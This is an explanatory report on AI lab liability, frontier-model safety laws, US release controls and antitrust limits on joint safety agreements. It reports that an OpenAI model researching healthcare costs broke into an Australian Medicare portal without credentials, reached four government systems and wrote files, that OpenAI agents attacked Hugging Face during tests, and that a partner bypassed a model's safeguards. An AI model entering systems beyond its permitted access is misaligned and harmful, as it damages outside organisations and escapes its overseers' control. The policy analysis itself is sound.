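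An $18 billion settlement like Meta's would take nearly six months of OpenAI's revenue, based on the $10 billion it took in during the third quarter, when it made a loss. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on a legal blog, says that bankruptcy is "now in the picture". That may be premature, because only eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, while 42 joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. Still, a lab might be unable to pay for the harm caused by ordinary failures, as well as by catastrophes.

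Two other kinds of case come closer to protecting outsiders. In November, California sued OpenAI, calling it a "public nuisance" and accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public health or safety, so the state doesn't have to show that the victims were customers. Courts disagree about how broadly the doctrine applies. California courts made paint companies pay toward removing old lead paint from homes, while Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids in 2021.

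*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that private plaintiffs have brought dozens of other suits. PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* mentions one alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. The people he shot were harmed as bystanders, so a case like this tests whether a lab is liable for harm a customer does to other people. OpenAI will presumably argue that the gunman caused the deaths. A plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI could have foreseen such use and reasonably prevented it.

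The attack on Hugging Face shows how awkwardly consumer law fits harm to outsiders. In August, fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI and told it to stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show that it had them under control (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama then opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws, even though the victim was another company (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

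From December 9, 2026, EU countries must apply a new product liability directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product will find it easier to claim compensation because they won't have to prove negligence, and courts may presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would help an injured patient but not the hospital.

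### Who paid for the Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model researching healthcare costs broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It got the server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The model reached four government systems in all.

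OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old training and testing records after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on September 10, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. That was 84 days after the breach and about four weeks after the discovery. OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared its early findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Government staff read the email the next day but didn't contact OpenAI for details until September 22.

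The damage seems to have been slight. OpenAI says its model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and neither side has found evidence that it reached patients' records, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Albanese also said the model wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September.

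Australian taxpayers paid for the government's response. The published accounts record an apology from OpenAI and an official inquiry into whether it broke the law, but no fine or compensation.

It isn't obvious which law would make OpenAI pay. Computer crime laws generally require someone to intend the unauthorized access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended it. Australia's data breach notification rules cover personal information, which the model apparently didn't obtain, and they place the duty to notify on the organization that holds the data. The government could sue for negligence, but the loss it could prove would be mainly staff time.

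Damages normally reflect the harm that happened, even if the same fault might have killed someone in a system that runs a hospital. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a small accident reveals a risk of a disaster too large for the lab to pay for. The court would charge the lab for that risk as well as the harm. American courts would have trouble awarding enough, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the cleanup cost a hypothetical $1 million, the most a court could comfortably award in total would be about $10 million, which OpenAI takes in every two hours or slightly more at its third-quarter rate.

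### What safety laws require

Three laws apply specifically to the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share much of their wording, while the EU's AI Act goes further.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Main duties to publish | A safety framework; a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework and related information | A summary of training data |
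| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Safety standard | The lab's own framework | The lab's own framework | A duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and protect the model from theft |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

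The strictest American duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's safety duties cover models that pose systemic risk, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations does so. Developers of models that were already on the European market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

SB 53 requires a lab to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, but doesn't set a standard that the framework must meet. This is an improvement on a voluntary promise, because California can fine a lab that ignores its framework. But the lab can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models in February 2026, and the law didn't prevent the change.

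The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a lab from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such prohibition.

In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic supported laws of this kind, including a third one in Illinois. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. Requiring labs to disclose their tests and accidents would, in his account, supply the evidence for better rules later. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules.

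The Medicare breach illustrates a large gap in the reporting duties. Under SB 53, labs mostly have to report only incidents involving death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, though the law also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Labs probably don't have to report an agent that breaks into a foreign statistics portal and hurts nobody. If such a breach did count, OpenAI's four-week delay would have been too long under both state laws. Even then, OpenAI would have had to tell officials in California or New York, who would have had to decide whether to tell Australia.

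The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. At its current rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million every six or seven minutes, so California's $1 million fine would hardly affect a launch date by itself, though bad publicity might matter more. The EU's 3% fine would come to about $2.4 billion, and the European Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the European market.

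The EU's law therefore comes closest to a common rule, because it binds every lab that sells in Europe, including American ones. Its weakness is that the duty to "assess and reduce" risks is vague. Labs can show that they comply by following an official code of practice, but the code still lets them define which risks are acceptable. Officials can challenge those definitions, and how strict the law is in practice depends on whether they do.

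### Federal control over releases

The US has no general federal safety law for frontier models. In July 2026, the law firm Paul Weiss described the federal position as a collection of executive orders and export control directives. These orders and directives give the government a surprising amount of power over model releases.

President Trump signed the main order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. A draft had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security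 Executive Order* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary, and the order says it doesn't authorize compulsory licensing. Just Security points out that Trump couldn't lawfully have created compulsory licensing by this order anyway, because the order cites no statute that would allow it.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department most likely used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never used export controls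 to restrict access to an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method exposed a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. The legal basis for the controls was also doubtful. When a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server, the model never leaves the country, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as unsettled whether the company has exported anything. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, so the question remains open.

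OpenAI had watched the government shut down its rival's best products, so it was unlikely to regard a government request as optional. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, as the government had asked, and it waited until July 8 for permission to launch more widely. This is why Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published his fuller argument as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He writes that no single step amounts to licensing, but the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

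Conner is a critic of the administration, but people on the right have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it "de facto involuntary licensing", and AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* calls it an "ad hoc licensing regime".

Unlike liability, this control operates before anyone is hurt and doesn't require a victim to trace the harm or prove a loss. But it works poorly as a common rule for labs. The administration finished the framework in early August and has refused to publish it, so a lab can't be sure what it must do or whether its rivals must do the same. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government didn't plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The framework also concerns the release of models, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal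 during internal work. Trump's order tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but that helps little when nobody intended the break-in.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's own proposal for a federal law became public by accident. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the main provisions:

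- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage.
- That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine labs and their models periodically. Labs could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.
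- Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.
- The law would override some state AI laws.

The draft bill infuriated safety advocates. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim argued that the draft could make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release, and might prevent stronger rules later. In June the Commerce Department needed only a letter to intervene, but under the draft, officials would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

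Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had supported since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas written as a bill. He added that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like, including ideas from Amodei's September essay that were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is understood to be asking for what's in it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

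Anthropic had good reason to want limits on the government's power, because it had just lost two products for 18 days because of a secret letter. Amodei's June essay asked for protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. But published standards and a right of appeal would give a lab much of that protection without making officials wait to act until a catastrophe is imminent.

The draft is also hard to reconcile with the same essay's comparison to aircraft. An aircraft maker must show that a new design is safe before the Federal Aviation Administration will certify it. Under the draft, a lab could release its model unless the government proved that it was extremely dangerous. The difference matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, which was Anthropic's position on biological weapons in February. A regulator like the aviation agency could hold back such a model until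 better tests were ready, whereas the draft would let the lab release it in the meantime.

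## Whether competition law stands in the way of safety agreements

No American law specifies how long a lab must test a model. Labs that tried to fill this gap by agreeing on a testing period or a slower pace would face an obstacle in competition law, under which agreements between rivals are suspect. The obstacle is serious for a joint limit on speed but much smaller for most other ways labs could cooperate on safety.

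### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify using two main tests.

Under the per se rule, certain types of agreement are illegal regardless of their justification. If two labs agree to charge $25 a month for a subscription, they can't defend the agreement by showing that the price is fair or that it pays for safety research. The same applies to rivals who agree to divide customers between them.

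Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's harms and benefits. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The defendants can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Courts apply this test to most agreements, and defendants usually win.

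Courts reserve the per se rule for types of agreement they know well. An agreement to slow AI down is new, which favors the rule of reason. But an agreement between rivals to produce less is one of the oldest kinds of cartel, and Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks a court could readily see a coordinated pause as a limit on output.

The penalties for an illegal agreement are heavy. Private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and any one participant may have to pay the whole amount. The government can also prosecute price fixers and similar offenders, who face up to ten years in prison.

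Section 1 applies only to agreements. In the invented example of two labs, outsiders lose 20 when both labs rush, but neither lab has violated section 1, because each decided alone. If the labs agree to test, outsiders lose nothing, but the labs may have to defend the agreement in court. Antitrust lawyers would reply that other laws are supposed to deal with the danger. They would be right about how the system should work, but for frontier AI those laws are weak.

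### The engineers who said price competition was dangerous

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered whether rivals may limit competition to keep the public safe. The society had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to compete on price. A client had to choose an engineer by reputation before discussing the fee. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer was supposed to withdraw.

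The society argued that engineers who had to underbid one another would do hasty work, and that buildings would become unsafe. The argument that AI labs are in a race to the bottom is the same, except that labs compete by releasing early rather than by bidding low. In both cases, many of the people at risk are outsiders, such as drivers who cross a bridge but had no part in hiring its engineer.

The Court accepted that price competition might lead some sellers to offer inferior work, but it rejected the defense. Under the rule of reason, a judge considers how an agreement affects competition, and a defendant can't argue that "competition itself is unreasonable". Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all kill people, so the Court thought an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", and an industry that wants one has to persuade Congress to grant it.

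Labs that agreed to slow down would therefore have trouble defending the agreement by arguing that it saves lives. They would have to show that it helps competition. This is possible for a common safety test, which lets customers compare products they can't inspect themselves, but much harder for a limit on how fast the products improve.

The Court did say that ethical rules can promote competition, and it objected to how broad the engineers' ban was, since it covered both simple and complex jobs and both expert and naive clients. So labs would have a better chance of defending an agreement about one specific danger than a general limit on how fast they develop AI.

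When the Court told engineers to compete, the states still licensed them and local officials still inspected buildings. Nobody routinely licenses frontier models in the US, so the decision is less reassuring when applied to AI, but it is still binding.

### Car makers who cooperated to do less

Two cases from the car industry show why officials distrust rivals who offer to work together to protect the public. In January 1969 the US government sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over devices that reduce smog. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to share their patents on them, and had presented this as cooperation in the public interest. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to install a device before the others did, so no company could gain by being first.

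The car makers had told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved several devices from independent makers, which made controls compulsory on the 1966 models. The car makers then found that they could have their own controls ready for those models. They settled the federal case in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no trial tested the government's account.

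The European Commission decided a similar case in July 2021. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had been meeting to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. The Commission found that from 2009 to 2014 the companies agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and on how far a car should go between refills. They also assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology allowed it. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total. Daimler, which had revealed the cartel, paid nothing.

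The companies hadn't fixed any prices. It was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for holding back technical development, which is close to what critics of a joint AI slowdown fear. But the Commission accepted the engineers' standard for the opening through which drivers refill the tank, their quality standards for the fluid, and their joint work on dosing software.

Both groups of car makers allegedly agreed to do less for the public than competition would have made them do, whereas labs that agreed to test longer would be doing more. But the two kinds of agreement can be hard for outsiders to tell apart, because "none of us will launch until all of us are ready" could serve either purpose. Even a well-meant standard can become a maximum, because if every lab promises eight weeks of testing, none gains anything by testing for twelve. Setting only a minimum and leaving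 each lab free to exceed it would help.

European competition law gives more weight than American law to effects on people outside the market. In 1999, the European Commission allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop producing and importing the least efficient models. It accepted that this reduced choice, but estimated that the benefits to society, mainly less pollution, were more than seven times the extra cost of the better machines. The case was easy because buyers also recovered that cost through lower electricity bills. Still, labs that sell in Europe could argue there that a safety agreement's benefits to society justify limiting competition, an argument the US Supreme Court has largely ruled out.

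### Which agreements are risky

Felstead's 2025 paper identifies four concerns about cooperation between labs: limits on output, price fixing, market division, and the exchange of sensitive business information. The risk given for each agreement below is an estimate based on older cases, since courts have little experience with AI labs.

| Agreement | Main concern | Legal risk | What would lower the risk |
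|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threats and incidents | Sensitive information | Low | Leaving out prices, customers and launch dates |
| Testing one another's released models | Sensitive information | Low | Publishing the results |
| Testing unreleased models together | Sensitive information | Moderate | An outside tester who keeps each lab's plans from the others |
| Common safety standards | Output limits, if they delay products | Low to moderate | Open meetings and freedom to exceed the standard |
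| A joint pause when a model proves dangerous | Output limits | High | A specific trigger and a fixed end |
| A joint limit on speed, or agreed release dates | Output limits | Very high | A law that imposes the limit instead |
| Dividing fields of AI between the labs | Market division | Very high | Each lab choosing its own fields |
| A common safety charge on subscriptions | Price fixing | Almost certainly illegal | Each lab setting its own price |

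Labs can share information about threats fairly safely because they can describe an attack without revealing what they plan to sell. Sharing access to unreleased models is riskier. A lab that tests a rival's next model learns how good it is and roughly when it will be released. The testing lab might then delay its own launch if it expects little competition.

Standards can also shut out a competitor. In the 1980s an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and it lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel makers could be liable. Small AI companies have reason to worry about being shut out in a similar way if the leading labs write the standards.

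The wording of an agreement can change which row of the table it belongs in. If labs promise not to release a model until it passes a certain test, they can still compete to pass it. A promise that every lab will wait eight weeks removes that competition and looks much more like an agreed release date. OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits on capability would be riskier still if labs set the limits by private agreement, because they would be deciding together how good their products may become.

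OpenAI may run a risk under competition law if it keeps one of its oldest safety promises. The company's charter says that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Felstead points out that a lab can stop competing on its own, but that assisting a rival presumably requires the rival's consent. The two would then have an agreement under which one of them leaves the market. He also notes that the charter doesn't define when the promise would apply, so the question may never arise.

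The agreements with the lowest legal risk are mostly those that only slightly reduce a lab's lead. A joint limit on speed carries the most legal risk, but in Gan's model it reduces the chance of catastrophe far more than audits do.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The subscribers' lawsuit of September 18, 2026, tests the riskiest kind of agreement. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* (2026) lists four plaintiffs: Charles Buist, Nick Spetsas and Cheyenne Hunt, all lawyers, and Christine Bullock. Their only claim, under section 1, is against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly are limiting output and quality, like a cartel of manufacturers that agrees to make fewer goods.

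The complaint described in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) relies on executives' public statements and press reports, without the secret emails or informer that most cartel cases depend on. The plaintiffs call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, so on their theory four companies that sincerely feared a catastrophe could still have broken the law.

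The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as the offer in the alleged agreement. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, lists the alleged acceptances. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan, and Demis Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. Two days later Altman said AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had been meeting in a working group since July.

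Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. The complaint presents the request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. The first inference is harsh on Amodei, because careful companies ask whether their plans are legal. Altman's reply is ambiguous. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) gives a fuller version, in which he was talking about consistent safety requirements and "the work of providing this confidence", which need not involve a limit on speed.

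The case has several weak points, starting with whether there was an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behavior by rivals alone isn't enough. The older *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) helps plaintiffs. In that case, a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all of them in each letter, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices. The distributors mostly went along, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had talked to one another. A public essay that invites rivals to slow down together looks somewhat similar. But the distributors changed their contracts, whereas nobody has shown that a lab changed its plans because others had agreed to change theirs. Amodei's essay also named no speed, date or model for the labs to agree on.

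The evidence is weakest against SpaceXAI. It consists mainly of Musk's posts, because the July statement and the working group, as Levine describes them, involve people from the other three companies.

Harm to subscribers is also hard to show. Their prices haven't risen, so they claim they are paying the same for a product that will improve more slowly, which they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge" in their complaint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 million people pay $20 a month and that a slowdown makes the service worth $18. They would lose $1.2 billion over a year, and triple damages would be $3.6 billion. But to measure the actual loss, a court would have to compare today's models with models that nobody built. The subscribers concede that an agreement made in September has not yet affected the products on sale, but argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives.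 Changed incentives may be enough to ask for an injunction, but they are a weak basis for damages.

The plaintiffs object only to what Huamani quotes them as calling the "shortcut" of "collective restraint". They accept a lab slowing down alone, and they accept the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, which the law protects anyway. In practice, it may be hard to tell whether a lab is acting alone. Anthropic was when it postponed its next round of training in November, but a lawyer could describe the delay as keeping its side of a bargain. A lab that has publicly called for a joint slowdown may therefore take a legal risk even when it slows down by itself.

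By October 3, all four companies had been served with the complaint but had not responded. OpenAI's answer was due on October 14 and the others' a day later. The court had not certified a class, which the plaintiffs need in order to represent other subscribers. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins is due to hold the first case conference on December 23.

### Whether legal doubt deters safety work

A lab may avoid an agreement that a court would eventually have approved, because it doesn't want to spend years finding out. In the invented two-lab example, an agreement to test is worth 1 to each lab. If a lab thought it had a one-in-three chance of having to pay the subscribers' hypothetical $3.6 billion, its expected cost would be 1.2, so it would stay out of the agreement and outsiders would lose 20.

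Felstead thinks this kind of fear matters, and Anthropic has asked for clarity about which safety cooperation is allowed. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only released ones, and suggests they may have feared regulators. That's possible, but rivals also have obvious commercial reasons to hide unreleased products. His article doesn't name a safety project that a lab abandoned on legal advice.

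The fear has some basis. In 2019, the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the Trump administration wanted. It closed the investigation early in 2020 without taking action, but other firms could see that cooperating for a public purpose might bring an investigation when the government dislikes that purpose, and Trump also dislikes the idea of an AI slowdown.

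However, much of the cooperation has gone ahead without any exemption, including the Frontier Model Forum, the September talks and the White House accord. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request a ruse, and they can reasonably ask what the labs want to do that they can't do already.

Most of the antitrust experts whose anonymous answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked them how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought the developers' incentives made them unfit to protect the public, and wanted regulation in advance. The most common answer was that ordinary law is good enough but the agencies should explain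 how they would apply it.

One expert contributor disagreed with part of that answer, arguing that if ordinary law is good enough because judges can weigh safety against competition, then it depends on weighing that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids. The expert added that allowing such weighing would invite companies to justify cartels by appealing to other good causes.

Sharing information about threats and testing models together are probably legal now, so clear guidance from the agencies could remove most of the doubt. Guidance wouldn't solve the problem for a joint limit on speed, because the main obstacle is the law itself and an agency can't overrule the Supreme Court. Labs that want such a limit need Congress to permit or impose it.

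### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to permit it on July 23, 2026. The sponsors' press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), presents the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese companies that copy American models. Google and several safety groups endorsed it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the published list of supporters.

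Besides sharing information, companies could agree under the bill to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI to reduce certain security risks (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, U.S. Senate, 2026). These risks include help with weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and self-improvement that could lead to any of these. The limits on testing could cover dangerous exercises like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

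The main conditions are:

- Before a joint delay begins, the companies must tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they are addressing and what they will restrict.
- Security must be the "exclusive purpose", which means that no more than an insubstantial part of the conduct serves any other purpose.
- If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for that purpose.
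- The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies can't prove this, or if it is likely to increase the security risks overall.

These conditions limit the protection the exemption offers. Subscribers could still sue, and the labs would have to open their records to prove their motives. Plaintiffs would probably quote Amodei's remark that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice "commercial advantage". A hostile administration could also use the Attorney General's power against an agreement. The listed risks include AI development by China that poses a threat, so officials could argue that an American delay increases that risk.

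The bill is generous to the labs in other ways. They would only have to notify the Justice Department, without waiting for its approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay may last. The department would have to keep the notice secret from the public, so subscribers and smaller rivals might never learn that the leading labs had agreed to hold back. Such secrecy is odd in a bill meant to build trust. Congress could fix much of this by requiring a public summary and an expiry date.

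Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support the bill because it would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. Tim Schnabel runs the Law Reform Institute, one of the groups that endorsed the bill. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill earlier in the year. As of September, however, Congress had still not enacted an exemption, according to the subscribers' complaint.

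The sponsors modeled their bill on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Felstead thinks the 2015 act may already cover some of what labs want to share. But a stopgap extension keeps the act in force only until December 11, 2026, and banks and utilities want Congress to extend it through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

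### The other remedies

| Remedy | Protects shared information and joint tests? | Protects a joint limit on speed? | Protects against private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks–Schiff bill | Yes | Yes, after notice | Yes, if the labs prove their purpose |
| Agency guidelines | Yes, from the agencies | Probably not | No |
| Business review letter | Yes, for the project described | Unlikely | No |
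| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | In part | No | It limits damages |
| Government-led talks | Only with a law behind them | Only with a law behind them | Only with a law behind them |

Guidelines are the quickest to produce. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had guidelines for cooperation between competitors, including "safety zones" for harmless projects, but withdrew them in December 2024 as outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who has since become the commission's chair, voted against the withdrawal, so Felstead sees some hope of a replacement.

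A lab can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a particular plan. The department can act quickly. In April 2020 it took only days to clear a plan by medical suppliers to coordinate deliveries of protective equipment. But neither guidelines nor letters bind private plaintiffs, so the subscribers could have filed the same lawsuit even if the department had approved everything the labs said.

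The National Cooperative Research and Production Act does affect private lawsuits. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of their project pay actual rather than triple damages. In the subscribers' hypothetical case, that would mean $1.2 billion instead of $3.6 billion. Joint safety research could probably qualify today. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't cover a pause. Felstead proposes amending it to allow restrictions tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered ability, through a transparent process with a time limit and a review. That would be narrower than the Banks–Schiff bill and more open to the public.

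Labs may have less legal protection in government-led talks than they expect. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up gasoline prices argued that federal officials had known about their program and encouraged it. The Supreme Court ruled that officials can't grant immunity that Congress hasn't authorized. By the same logic, antitrust law would still treat an agreement on speed reached at the White House as an agreement between rivals.

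The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and it gives companies that follow them a defense against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no less restrictive arrangement would work. The government used this power for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. It is uncertain whether the power could cover an agreement to slow AI development, and an administration that opposes regulation is unlikely to use it that way.

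A binding public rule would avoid most of these difficulties. If Congress required every lab to pass a safety test before releasing a model, a lab that waited would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its rivals. The subscribers want governments to write the safety rules, as do many people who think the race does harm.
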